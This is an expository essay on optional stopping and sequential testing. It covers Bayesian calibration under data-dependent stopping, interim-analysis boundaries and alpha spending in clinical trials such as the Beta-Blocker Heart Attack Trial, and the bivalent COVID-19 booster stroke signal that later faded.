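When the odds against the null hypothesis are 19 to 1, its posterior probability is 5%, so k = 19 is a natural comparison with the 5% significance level. An experimenter who keeps tossing a fair coin is certain to reach a p-value of 0.05 eventually, but the chance of ever reaching a posterior probability of 5% for the null is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%.

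The bound is higher for a tester who doubts the null hypothesis from the start. If the tester gives the fair coin a prior probability of only 20%, the odds are already 4 to 1 against it, and a Bayes factor of 4.75 is enough to bring them to 19 to 1. A fair coin could then produce this false conclusion with probability up to 21%. If the prior probability is 80%, the Bayes factor must reach 76, and the bound is 1.3%.

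The protection comes from requiring more evidence as the data accumulate. Suppose a million tosses give 501,000 heads, and under the alternative every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The two-sided p-value is 0.046, but the Bayes factor is about 108 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

David Cox objected at the 1959 meeting that such a result partly prejudges the question. After so many tosses the only serious possibilities are a fair coin or a very small bias, and the prior gave small biases very little probability. If someone had specified p = 0.501 in advance, the same tosses would favour that bias by 7.4 to 1. I. J. Good, a British Bayesian, suggested that a prior for a very large experiment might need to put more weight near zero bias. Savage conceded that the usual priors were often unsuitable, but he did not think this justified a method that conflicts with every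 prior.

Savage's defence answers Armitage's question for a simple null hypothesis, and its bound holds whether or not the alternative's prior is sensible. But a Bayesian usually reports odds, and whether those odds can be taken at face value depends on the prior.

### Odds that can be taken at face value

Suppose half of all coins are fair and the rest have a bias drawn at random from the tester's prior. Among experiments that stop with a Bayes factor of 19, biased coins outnumber fair ones by 19 to 1. Statisticians call such odds *calibrated*. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020) give a short proof in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*. Each record with a Bayes factor of 19 is, by definition, 19 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. Summing the probabilities of all the records at which a given rule stops with that value leaves the ratio unchanged.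 The argument works for any stopping rule and resembles the one Wald used for his thresholds.

Jeffrey Rouder, a psychologist, showed the same thing by simulation in 2014. De Heide and Grünwald repeated and extended his work in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2018). Each of 40,000 simulated experiments stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or at 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses were true in nearly that ratio.

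These simulations drew the size of each real effect from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald then fixed the effect size at 0.3 standard deviations and used a common default prior. With a fixed sample size, the stated odds were somewhat off. With optional stopping, the errors were much larger, and experiments that stopped early gave odds that were considerably too high on average.

In the coin example, the syndicate's alternative gives every p equal weight. Suppose that the biased coins in fact all land heads 60% of the time. After eight straight heads the stated Bayes factor is 28, but that record is only 4.3 times as probable with a 60% coin as with a fair one. The prior gives too much weight to heavily biased coins, which are the ones likely to produce long opening runs. After 66 heads in 100 tosses the stated factor is too low, at 22 when the true ratio is 85. An experimenter who stops at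 a threshold of 20 will therefore overstate the evidence when the experiment ends quickly and understate it when it takes a long time.

De Heide and Grünwald point out that most Bayesians in practice choose priors partly for convenience and do not fully believe them. This weakens the reply that the tester should have used a better prior. For example, when the default prior in their simulations is applied to a new fertiliser for corn that usually grows two metres tall, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that the fertiliser adds six metres or more. They conclude that only someone whose prior represents their real beliefs can ignore optional stopping completely.

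Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives more weight to values of p about which the experiment is expected to be more informative. Tom's experiment lasts longer when heads are very common, so his prior puts more weight on high values of p than Ruth's. From the same nine heads and three tails, her posterior estimate of p is 0.731 and his is 0.760. Two Bayesians who use Jeffreys' rule disagree because their stopping rules differ, as two users of p-values do, though by much less. Tom's prior is also *improper*, meaning that its total weight is infinite, so nobody could check calibration by drawing coins from it.

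### Null hypotheses with many values

Kerridge's bound is for a simple null hypothesis. Suppose instead that the null hypothesis allows any probability of heads p from 0 to 1/2, and that the tester initially considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. If the first three tosses are heads, the odds are already 15 to 1 that the coin favours heads.

Savage discussed a case of this kind in reply to Armitage. If p is drawn at random from the values in the null hypothesis, the chance of ever reaching odds of 10 to 1 against that hypothesis is at most one in ten. This bound is an average over those values, and the chance is much higher for some of them. A coin with p exactly 1/2 is certain to reach 10 to 1 eventually, because the odds in a long stream depend on the standardised sum, which passes every fixed level. A coin with p slightly below 1/2 is almost certain to reach 10 to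 1 as well. Savage's defence was that the tester had felt sure from the outset that p was not so close to 1/2.

That reply is consistent, but it is little help to someone testing one particular coin. If that coin is fair, the tester will be misled, and averaging over other coins that might have been tossed does not prevent this. An e-process avoids the problem because its guarantee holds for each coin in the null hypothesis.

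According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), Bayesian control of false alarms under optional stopping holds for simple null hypotheses if the prior does not depend on the sample size, and for some composite nulls with special priors, but can fail otherwise. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) adds that most null hypotheses in trials are composite, and that for composite nulls most Bayes factors lack the property that an e-process needs.

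The main exception concerns quantities, such as an unknown standard deviation, that appear in both hypotheses but are not themselves of interest. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that, with a suitable prior on such a quantity, calibration holds whatever its true value, provided the stopping rule does not depend on the units of measurement. For example, an experimenter may stop when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because changing from metres to feet would move the stopping point.

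A stranger failure arises if the prior is only *finitely additive*. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some Bayesians require this only of finite lists, which lets them say that every positive whole number is equally likely, each with probability zero. Suppose one hypothesis says that a number was drawn this way, and the other says that it is the number of tosses a fair coin needed to give its first head. Any number that turns up has positive probability under the coin hypothesis and zero probability under the other, so the tester is certain to decide for the coin, even when that is wrong.

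This is a foregone conclusion of the kind Savage thought impossible. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1996 that it cannot happen with priors that obey the ordinary addition rule. Few testers would deliberately choose a prior that breaks this rule, so the ordinary default priors are the more serious weakness in practice.

### Why a regulator might still care

In *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2018), the philosopher Greg Gandenberger accepts the Bayesian position on belief but argues that stopping rules can still matter to decisions. Gandenberger imagines two scientists who test the same drug and get identical results. Mammona would profit from approval and samples until the data look good enough or the money runs out. Charis wants approval only if the drug works, and fixes the number of patients in advance.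 The regulator, Krino, should believe the same thing about the drug after either report. But if Krino treats the reports alike, future scientists will learn that they can profit by using Mammona's rule.

The seven tosses in Fletcher's example show what Krino could lose. Suppose a fair coin represents a useless drug and a 60% coin represents a useful one. Suppose also that Krino considers the two equally probable and both kinds of mistake equally bad, and approves the drug whenever the data favour the 60% coin.

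| | Useless drug approved | Useful drug approved |
|---|---|---|
| Always seven tosses | 50% | 71% |
| Stop when the data look favourable, or at seven | 73% | 85% |

The early stopper's rule raises the approval rate by 23 percentage points for useless drugs and by only about 14 for useful ones. Each approval is reasonable given what Krino has seen. The loss arises because, when an experiment stops after one favourable toss, Krino doesn't see the other six, which might have changed the decision.

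In Gandenberger's model, Krino announces in advance how strong the evidence must be under each rule, and Mammona then chooses the rule that gives her the better chance of approval. Krino should demand more from the early stopper whenever

extra wrong approvals × P × W > extra right approvals,

where P is the prior odds that the drug is useless and W is how much worse a wrong approval is than a missed one. In the table both P and W are 1, and the condition holds. Krino may then even refuse to consider early-stopped experiments at all, as users of p-values often do.

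This argument works only if the decision influences later experiments. Gandenberger tests it with a case in which the sole survivor of an apocalypse finds a supply of the drug and Mammona's report. Nobody remains to learn from the survivor's choice, so the survivor should ignore how Mammona decided to stop. Some readers will find this hard to accept, but the usual fear that dishonest experimenters will exploit the rule no longer applies.

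In *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999), Andrew Backe argues that the stopping rule helps us assess how well a proposed experiment can tell hypotheses apart, and that Bayesians and their critics should both reject some rules before any data arrive. Daniel Steel went further in *A Bayesian way to make stopping rules matter*, showing that some Bayesian measures of support depend on the stopping rule, although adopting one of them means giving up two other useful Bayesian principles.

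### The first crossing on each view

Suppose a tester starts with even prior odds on whether a coin is fair. The Bayes factor against fairness reaches 19 for the first time, but the tester keeps tossing and it falls to 3.

For someone who relies on error rates, the crossing is an event in a procedure. A fair coin would produce it at most once in 19 attempts, and later tosses do not change that figure, so the tester may let the rejection stand. But to use the figure, one must know which event the tester was waiting for, so Tom's 0.033 is valid only if he really was waiting for the third tail.

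On the Bayesian view, the first crossing only marks a moment when the evidence had a certain strength. A Bayes factor of 19 means the same whether the experimenter was waiting for it or stopped because the telephone rang. Once the factor has fallen to 3, the fair coin's posterior probability is back up to 25%, and a Bayesian who announced at 19 that the coin was biased should withdraw or at least weaken the announcement.

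When the null hypothesis is simple and the prior is fixed in advance, a value of 19 gives both odds of 19 to 1 against the null and a 1/19 limit on the probability of a false alarm. If the null hypothesis contains many distributions, the odds may be 19 to 1 without that limit holding. An e-process restores the limit, but its value is no longer the odds a Bayesian would report.

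## Clinical trials stopped at an interim analysis

While a clinical trial continues, some patients receive what may be the worse treatment. An independent committee therefore usually examines the results several times before the planned end. Each examination is an *interim analysis*, and a *group-sequential* design lets the trial stop at any of them. According to *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994), a US report completed in 1967 set out the principle that a trial should last no longer than it takes to establish a benefit.

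### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

In the 1970s doctors suspected that beta-blockers, which dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart, might help people survive after a heart attack. Earlier trials had been inconclusive, some because they were too small. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (Friedman, DeMets and Hardy) describes the larger trial that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1978. Its doctors enrolled 3,837 people who had had a heart attack 5 to 21 days earlier and randomly gave each either the beta-blocker propranolol or a placebo. The planners expected about 17.5% of the placebo group and 13.75% of the propranolol group to die within three years.

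The trial's statistic compared the deaths in the two groups with the number expected if the drug made no difference, and behaved like a z-score. The monitoring board planned seven looks, roughly six months apart. It used a boundary that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming had just devised, which starts very high and falls with each look. For seven looks, Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, give the final threshold as 2.063. The threshold at each earlier look is 2.063 divided by the square root of the share of the data collected by then.

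| Look | Date | Boundary | Observed statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 1979 | 5.46 | below the boundary |
| 2 | October 1979 | 3.86 | above 1.96, below the boundary |
| 3 | March 1980 | 3.15 | below the boundary |
| 4 | October 1980 | 2.73 | below the boundary |
| 5 | April 1981 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| 6 | October 1981 | 2.23 | 2.82 |
| 7 | June 1982 | 2.06 | not held |

An ordinary 5% threshold would have stopped the trial by October 1979, little more than a year after enrolment began.

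At the fifth look, the result fell just short of the stopping boundary, just as a trial of a similar drug, timolol, reported that deaths had fallen from 16.2% to 10.4%. The board still recommended continuing. Propranolol's long-term effects were unknown, and every patient was at least six months past the heart attack. There was no evidence that starting a beta-blocker so late helped, so the board did not think it was depriving the placebo group of a proven treatment.

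By the sixth look, after an average of 25 months, 9.8% of the placebo group and 7.2% of the propranolol group had died. *A randomized trial of propranolol in patients with acute myocardial infarction* (1982) reports 1,916 patients in the propranolol group, so these percentages correspond to about 188 and 138 deaths.

The statistic had crossed the boundary, but before deciding whether to stop, the board also considered *conditional power*, the probability that the final result would be significant given the data so far. The statisticians assumed that propranolol would have no further benefit in the remaining nine months, and found that stopping on this basis would raise the false alarm rate to at most 5.5%. By Ville's inequality, that corresponds to a conditional power of about 91%, since 5%/0.91 is 5.5%. If the looks were equally spaced, the remaining patients would have had to do better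 on placebo by about 1.45 standard errors to bring the final statistic below 2.06.

More data would have added little precision to the one-year and two-year results, though somewhat more to the three-year ones. Patients had also been promised in the consent form that the study would stop as soon as propranolol was known to be beneficial. But patients would be taking the drug indefinitely, and hardly anyone had been followed for four years. Some board members also worried that doctors would find a trial that stopped early less convincing. The board voted narrowly to recommend stopping, and the institute ended the trial nine months early.

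### Boundaries for five looks

Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same z-score at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's, published in 1979, instead keeps the z-score multiplied by the square root of the share of data constant. This product is a running total of the evidence, on a scale where it equals the ordinary z-score at the planned end. For a two-sided 5% test with five equally spaced looks, Proschan and colleagues' constants give these thresholds, with the ordinary p-value in brackets:

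| Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.413 (0.016) | 4.562 (0.000005) |
| 40% | 2.413 (0.016) | 3.226 (0.0013) |
| 60% | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.634 (0.008) |
| 80% | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.281 (0.023) |
| 100% | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.040 (0.041) |

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated looks inflate the false positive rate. Both constants come from running that calculation in reverse to find thresholds that bring the overall rate back to 5%.

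Pocock's rule makes an early stop much easier, but a trial that reaches its planned end with a z-score of 2.2 fails. Adding one interim look with Pocock's boundary also lowers a trial's power from 85% to about 81%, and restoring it takes about 10% more patients. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary needs a much smaller increase, which was one reason the heart trial's board chose it. The board also wanted early results to be extreme before acting on them, because early patients may be unrepresentative and chance imbalances are larger in small samples.

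A still simpler rule, from the radiology researcher J. L. Haybittle, requires a z-score of 3 at every interim look and 1.96 at the end, so it would not have stopped the heart trial at 2.82. Proschan and colleagues point out that under this rule a drug can reach significance after a batch of bad results. Suppose the z-score is 2.8 at the fourth of five looks, so the trial continues. If the last batch of patients does worse on the drug, with a z-score of −1 for that batch alone, the overall z-score falls to 2.06, which is now significant. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is the steepest that avoids this, because it is a constant line for the running total, and a total below the line cannot cross it by falling.

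### Spending the error rate

After the heart trial ended, critics noted that the boundary calculation assumed equal numbers of deaths between interim analyses, but the board had met when scheduling allowed. Nobody knew, either, which threshold would have applied if the board had wanted an extra meeting, for instance a month after the sixth analysis.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets answered this in 1983 with the *alpha spending function*. The planners fix in advance how much of the 5% false alarm rate the trial may have used by the time a fraction t of the information has arrived. DeMets and Lan give two functions that imitate the older boundaries:

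O'Brien–Fleming type: a(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t)

Pocock type: a(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Both functions start at 0 and reach 5% at t = 1. When 40% of the information has been collected, the Pocock type has spent 2.6% and the O'Brien–Fleming type 0.19%.

Suppose the committee first meets at t = 0.5 and uses the O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function. It may spend 0.56%, so the threshold is 2.77, the z-score that a useless drug exceeds in either direction with that probability. If the next meeting is at t = 0.75, the function has risen to 2.36%, which leaves another 1.80% to spend. The committee sets the new threshold so that a useless drug has a 1.80% chance of staying within the first threshold at the first look and exceeding the new one at the second. The calculation uses only the looks that have taken place, so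 the committee doesn't need to know when it will meet again.

In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number forecast for the whole trial. The heart trial's planners assumed that 18% of placebo patients would die within three years, but the observed figure was about 12.5%. A forecast that is too high makes t too small and the threshold too strict.

A committee could abuse the method by scheduling extra looks at the data whenever the result came close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with the two usual functions this barely changes the false alarm rate, even if the committee more than doubles the number of looks. A planner who deliberately chose an awkward function could double the false alarm rate.

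Even with a flexible schedule, a trial's result can fall just short of the threshold for stopping. *Experience collecting interim data on mortality* tabulates the interim looks of RALES, a trial of a drug for severe heart failure. At the fourth look, in March 1998, the z-score was 3.02 against a critical value of 3.04, with 304 deaths on placebo and 241 on treatment. By the data cutoff for the next look, less than five months later, another 47 placebo patients and 28 treated patients had died.

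An e-process would allow any number of looks at the data without a spending function. However, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* found that in a simulated trial with 20 looks, it had 72.3% power, compared with 86.1% for a group-sequential rule.

### Results that arrive after the decision

When a trial stops, the most recently enrolled patients have often been treated but not yet had their outcomes measured. Their results arrive after the decision to stop, a situation statisticians call *overrunning*. The ASCLEPIOS trial tested a drug given immediately after a stroke and assessed patients 90 days later. *Overrunning in clinical trials* (Baldi, Azzolina and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the trial stopped recruiting in September 1990, when an analysis of 140 patients indicated that the drug was ineffective. The final analysis a year later covered 229 patients.

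Regulators expect trials to include such data, but the boundary was designed for the analysis that led to the stop. Statisticians have three main ways to add the late results:

- The *deletion method* treats the look that stopped the trial as if it had never happened and replaces it with one that includes the late data.
- The *combined p-value method* calculates one p-value for the data up to the stop, allowing for the earlier looks, and another for the late data alone. It converts both to z-scores and adds them with weights whose squares sum to 1.
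- The *repeated confidence interval method* calculates an interval at every look, using the boundary value in place of 1.96. All the intervals contain the true effect at once with 95% probability, as in a confidence sequence, but only over the planned number of looks. The late data simply produce a new interval.

The methods can disagree. Suppose a trial with five O'Brien–Fleming looks stops at the third with a z-score of 2.70, just above the threshold of 2.634. Late results then add 10% more data, in which patients on the drug do slightly worse than controls, with a z-score of −0.5. The z-score for all the data is 2.42. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold for that amount of data is 2.51, so the result is no longer significant under the deletion method, and the repeated confidence interval now includes zero. The combined method, with weights based on the amount of data in each part, gives a p-value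 of about 0.016, still significant at the overall 5% level.

Baldi and colleagues simulated how often late data reverse the conclusion of a trial that stopped early. They used two designs, one loosely based on ASCLEPIOS, with 1,248 patients and three analyses, and one testing whether a new drug was no worse than an existing one, with 198 patients. Each simulation began with a trial that had only just crossed its stopping boundary, and they then generated 100,000 versions of the late data. Late data amounting to only 5% to 10% could lower the chance of confirming the early conclusion to below 60%, even when the drug worked. Reversals were most common with the deletion and repeated interval methods.

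Those figures apply to trials that barely crossed the boundary, and Baldi and colleagues judged the final p-values against the strict thresholds for an interim look. Hall and Ding (2008), in *Sequential tests and estimates after overrunning based on p-value combination*, discuss earlier simulations that covered all trials, in which perhaps 3% or 4% of verdicts changed. They report that reversals are rare with O'Brien–Fleming designs. Reversal is therefore a real risk after a narrow crossing, but the risk is much smaller when a committee stops a trial well above the boundary.

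One version of the combined method sets its weights in advance, based on the amounts of data expected under the null hypothesis. Because a trial of a useless drug usually runs to its end, these weights give the late patients very little influence. In the simulations, this version never changed a conclusion, even when the drug was useless and there was a lot of late data.

The deletion method has the opposite problem when looks are frequent. The first MADIT trial compared an implanted defibrillator with drug treatment, and its statisticians checked the results every week. The data that arrived after the trial stopped favoured the defibrillator more strongly, and Hall and Ding's combined p-value fell from 0.0084 to 0.0009. With the deletion method, the p-value stayed at 0.0084. Removing the last look removes only a week of monitoring, so the p-value still includes every earlier chance of crossing.

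### Continuing past the boundary

A committee may also deliberately continue a trial after the statistic has crossed the threshold. DeMets and Lan give the example of a drug that delays the onset of AIDS while deaths appear to be rising. In theory the null hypothesis stays rejected whatever happens next, as with the test martingale that falls after reaching 20. In practice, they write, clinicians and even statisticians may feel uncomfortable with this, and the committee tends to judge the result again when more data are in.

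If a trial continues after crossing a boundary, it has spent some of its error rate on a rejection that it did not use. DeMets and Lan describe a way to recover that error rate by replacing the past thresholds with infinity and recalculating the later ones. Lan, Lachin and Bautista (2003), in *Over‐ruling a group sequential boundary*, found that this has a negligible effect on both the false alarm rate and power with an O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function. With a Pocock type, it causes a small further loss of power.

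They also proposed a simpler rule, in which a committee that overrules a crossing uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96 at later looks. This cannot increase the total number of false alarms, because a committee can use the lower threshold only after the statistic has crossed the original boundary. Every false alarm under the new rule would therefore have been one under the old rule too.

The difference in power comes from how early a crossing can happen. A trial that just crosses Pocock's boundary at the first of five looks has a z-score of 2.413 on a fifth of its data. If the drug has the effect that a trial of this size would detect with 90% power, the chance that the final z-score is above 1.96 is about 97%. For a trial that just crosses the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the third look, it is about 98.5%. If the drug has no effect, the chances are 16% for the Pocock trial and 55% for the O'Brien–Fleming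 trial. Continuing to the end would undo most false alarms at Pocock's first look but would also lose a few real effects.

Trials with more than one question often continue collecting data after answering the first. A trial might first test whether a drug reduces deaths and, if that test succeeds, use the same error rate to test whether it reduces hospital admissions. Doctors still record deaths while they wait for enough data on admissions, and the evidence on deaths may weaken.

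In *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures*, Kluge and Brannath (2026) compare two kinds of p-value for trials with interim analyses. A *repeated p-value* measures the evidence at the current look, corrected for the number of looks. A *sequential p-value* is the lowest repeated p-value so far. Suppose the limit is 0.025 and the repeated p-value for deaths is 0.02 at the second look and 0.04 at the third. Under the sequential p-value, the conclusion that the drug prevents deaths still stands, but a confidence interval based on the current data no longer rules out that the drug has no effect. Kluge and Brannath propose judging each hypothesis by the latest repeated p-value, so a conclusion can be withdrawn. To compensate, their method uses the strength of the earlier evidence to raise the significance levels, and it is more powerful than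 similar earlier methods that use only the current look.

### Why the estimate is too large

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points. Many identical trials test it, each with an analysis halfway through and another at the end, using O'Brien–Fleming thresholds of 2.80 and 1.98. Each trial is large enough that a single analysis at the end would have 90% power.

| | Share of trials | Average estimated effect |
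|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 31% | 15.0 points |
| Ran to the end | 69% | 8.9 points |
| All trials | 100% | 10.8 points |

A trial can stop halfway only if its estimate is high at that point, so the trials that stop are mostly the lucky ones. The trials that continue exclude those lucky results, so their average estimate is too low.

The two errors do not cancel out. By Wald's identity, the good and bad luck accumulated by the time of stopping averages zero over all trials. But each estimate divides a trial's accumulated luck by its amount of data, and lucky trials stop early with less data, so good luck counts for more than bad luck in the average estimate. If an analyst instead pools all the trials and weights each by its amount of data, the average is exactly 10.

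Statisticians can correct a single trial's estimate by taking the stopping rule into account. Hall and Ding report *median-unbiased* estimates, which are as likely to be too high as too low. In the heart trial, the observed reduction in deaths was 26.5%, more than the 21.25% the planners had expected. But the trial stopped near its planned end, and stopping that late tends to exaggerate an effect less than stopping halfway.

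In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues measured the exaggeration in published research by comparing 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same questions. The relative risk (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the completed ones. If completed trials found a relative risk of 0.80, stopped trials would typically find about 0.57. The gap did not depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule. It was largest when the stopped trial had fewer than 500 outcome events, as the heart trial did, with about 326 deaths.

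Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected in letters to the journal that such a comparison would show a gap even if nothing had gone wrong. In the blood pressure example, the stopped trials average 15.0 and the completed ones 8.9, though all tested the same drug by the same sound rule. Completed trials are the wrong comparison because early stopping has removed the best results from that group. For the same reason, a review that leaves out stopped trials will underestimate the benefit.

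This objection explains part of the gap. If the true relative risk were 0.80, the two-look design would give averages of about 0.72 for stopped trials and 0.82 for completed ones, a ratio of 0.87. Something else must lower the ratio to 0.71. Smaller trials may have stopped on less data, which would fit the finding about 500 events, or journals may tend to publish striking results. Whichever explanation is right, a doctor reading a single small trial that stopped early should expect the true benefit to be smaller than reported.

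Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney of the US National Cancer Institute reviewed trials from the institute's cooperative groups that had stopped or reported early between 1990 and 2005 because of positive results. The benefits generally held up with longer follow-up. This supports the decisions to stop more than the size of the early estimates, because the later totals include the early results, and the effect of any luck in them shrinks only as new events accumulate.

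## A vaccine safety signal that faded

A trial committee can end a trial when the data cross a threshold. Vaccine safety monitors usually keep counting after a crossing because vaccination continues, so they see what happens to the evidence next. In September 2022 Americans began receiving bivalent boosters, COVID-19 vaccines aimed at both the original virus and the Omicron variant. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) monitored them through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the health records of about 12.5 million people in nine healthcare organisations.

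### The weekly test

*COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) describes the design. Each week, analysts compared the rate of ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked blood vessel) in days 1–21 after the booster with the rate in days 22–42. For a stroke on 1 December, the risk group was people boosted between 10 and 30 November, and the comparison group was people boosted between 20 October and 9 November. The analysts matched people in the two groups by age group, sex, race or ethnicity and healthcare organisation. Everyone in both groups had chosen to have the booster, which removes much of the bias that comes from comparing people who accept vaccines with people who don't.

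The rate ratio is the stroke rate in the risk interval divided by the rate in the comparison interval. The null hypothesis was that the booster did not raise the risk in the first three weeks, and the programme declared a signal if the one-sided p-value was below 0.01.

The threshold of 0.01 comes from an alpha-spending plan in the programme's protocol, *Rapid Cycle Analysis (RCA) to monitor the safety of COVID-19 vaccines* (Klein, Donahue and Weintraub, 2022). The plan keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% and uses the same threshold at every look, as in Pocock's boundary. For the first vaccine doses, it allowed 104 weekly looks over two years and set the threshold at 0.0048. For young children, with one year of looks, the threshold was 0.0061. Boosters also had one year of looks, but their threshold was looser, at 0.01, because the planners expected about a fifth of all the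 follow-up to be available at the first look.

That expectation was written before the bivalent booster existed and doesn't seem to fit it. The first weekly analysis, in mid-October 2022, gave a rate ratio of 0, so it can hardly have contained a fifth of the eventual data. The true chance of a false alarm was therefore probably a little above 5%. The stroke signal doesn't depend on this, because its p-value of 0.005 on 8 January 2023 was also below 0.0061.

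The number of outcomes matters more. The 5% applies to each outcome separately, and the protocol accounts for the number of outcomes only informally. It lists 19 outcomes for testing, which makes 76 comparisons across two vaccines and two adult age groups. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect about four false alarms. The real number would be lower because some outcomes are too rare to produce a small p-value easily. The only comparison that ever signalled was stroke after Pfizer's booster in people aged 65 and over.

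### The signal and its decline

The rate ratio was 3.95 in the second week and 4.38 in the third, but there were too few strokes to produce a signal. The first signal came in late November, when the ratio was 1.92, and every weekly analysis met the criterion up to 8 January. After that, the data met it only intermittently, according to a February presentation, *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro, 2023). By the time of an April presentation, *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (Shimabukuro, 2023), ten weekly analyses in a row had not met it.

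| Data up to | Strokes, days 1–21 | Strokes, days 22–42 | Rate ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value | Below 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2023 | 130 | 92 | 1.47 (1.11–1.95) | 0.005 | yes |
| 4 February 2023 | 143 | 117 | 1.36 (1.05–1.76) | 0.011 | no |
| 8 April 2023 | 158 | 145 | 1.26 (0.99–1.60) | 0.032 | no |

Some decline was likely whether or not the vaccine raised the risk of stroke, because an estimate tends to be high by chance when it first crosses a threshold, as in trials that stop early. The strokes added after 8 January also suggested a slightly lower risk. If we treat each estimate as an average weighted by its precision, their rate ratio was about 0.85, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 1.3.

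The table gives ordinary 95% intervals. The protocol deliberately doesn't widen them to allow for repeated looks, in keeping with a preference among epidemiologists for putting less weight on p-values. An interval matched to the 0.01 threshold would run from about 1.05 to 2.05 in January and from 0.95 to 1.68 in April.

The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced the signal on 13 January, about seven weeks after it first appeared. In the notice, the CDC (2023) explained that a signal needs confirmation from formal studies and may be due to something other than the vaccine. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* that the 130 strokes had occurred among about 550,000 people. If the January ratio had been entirely due to the vaccine, the vaccine would have caused about 42 extra strokes, or one for every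 13,000 people. The agencies thought it "very unlikely" that the risk was real and did not change their advice to have the booster. Critics quoted in the article objected mainly to the announcement, which the agencies posted on their websites with few details after a newspaper had been briefed.

### Too many strokes or too few

A high rate ratio can mean unusually many strokes in the risk interval or unusually few in the comparison interval. To tell these apart, the analysts compared boosted people with people who were eligible for the booster but hadn't received it. In data up to 10 December, the rate ratio against the unboosted was 1.07 for days 1–21 and 0.76 for days 22–42. Dividing 1.07 by 0.76 gives 1.41, so most of the signal came from an unusually low stroke rate in the comparison interval. By April, the ratio for days 1–21 was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.19.

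In this comparison, a ratio near 1 could still hide some harm if people who accept boosters are healthier than those who don't. Nobody has explained why strokes should be rarer three to six weeks after a booster, and Shimabukuro and Klein mention confounders that change over time as one possibility. If such a confounder affected the results, the 5% false alarm rate doesn't account for it, because that rate holds only if a harmless vaccine gives equal stroke rates in the two intervals.

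The analysts also looked at people who got a flu vaccine on the same day as the Pfizer booster. Among those given one of the stronger flu vaccines for older adults (high-dose or adjuvanted), there were 40 strokes in days 1–21 and 20 in days 22–42, a rate ratio of 2.00, compared with 1.03 among people who had no flu vaccine that day. But the stroke rate among unboosted people implied about 34.5 strokes in each interval for the group with the stronger flu vaccines, so here too the shortfall in the comparison interval was larger than the excess in the risk interval. The analysts also chose this subgroup after seeing the signal, so its p-value of 0.010 is weaker evidence than it would be in a planned test. In the April data, the subgroup's rate ratio had fallen to 1.59, with an interval from 0.99 to 2.61.

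### What the formal studies found

The largest study, *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (2024), covered 5.4 million people aged 65 and over on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. It used a *self-controlled case series*, which includes only people who had the event and compares different periods for the same person, so lasting differences between people cancel out. Among 11,001 people who had a stroke after a bivalent booster, it compared the stroke rates in days 1–21 and 22–42 with the rate in days 43–90. The rate ratios ranged from 0.72 to 1.12, and none was statistically significant.

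The results for same-day flu vaccines were less clear. After the Pfizer booster and a stronger flu vaccine, the rate of non-haemorrhagic stroke in days 22–42 was 1.20 times the control rate (interval 1.01 to 1.42), or about three extra strokes per 100,000 doses. But days 22–42 were the Datalink's comparison interval, when it had recorded unusually few strokes in people given the same combination of vaccines, so the Medicare result points in the opposite direction. After a stronger flu vaccine, with or without the booster, the ratio for the same days was 1.09. ACP Internist's *COVID-19 vaccines not associated with stroke risk, study finds* (2024) interprets the combined result as a very small increase that probably came from the flu vaccine. That is plausible, but the evidence for an increase is weak because the study made many comparisons and the interval starts at 1.01.

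Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024), in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, found a relative incidence of 0.90 in the 21 days after the Pfizer booster. They studied members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, which belongs to the Datalink, so the study isn't fully independent of the original signal. In people under 65 who had a flu vaccine the same day, the relative incidence over 42 days was 2.13, with an interval that started at 1.01. When the researchers read the medical charts, they confirmed only 24 of the 37 strokes in that group, and the interval then included 1. Xu, Sy and colleagues (2025), in *A three-part model for the self-controlled case series design*, reanalysed the under-65s and found no overall increase. They found an increase among people infected with the coronavirus in the previous year, but had not yet checked those strokes against charts.

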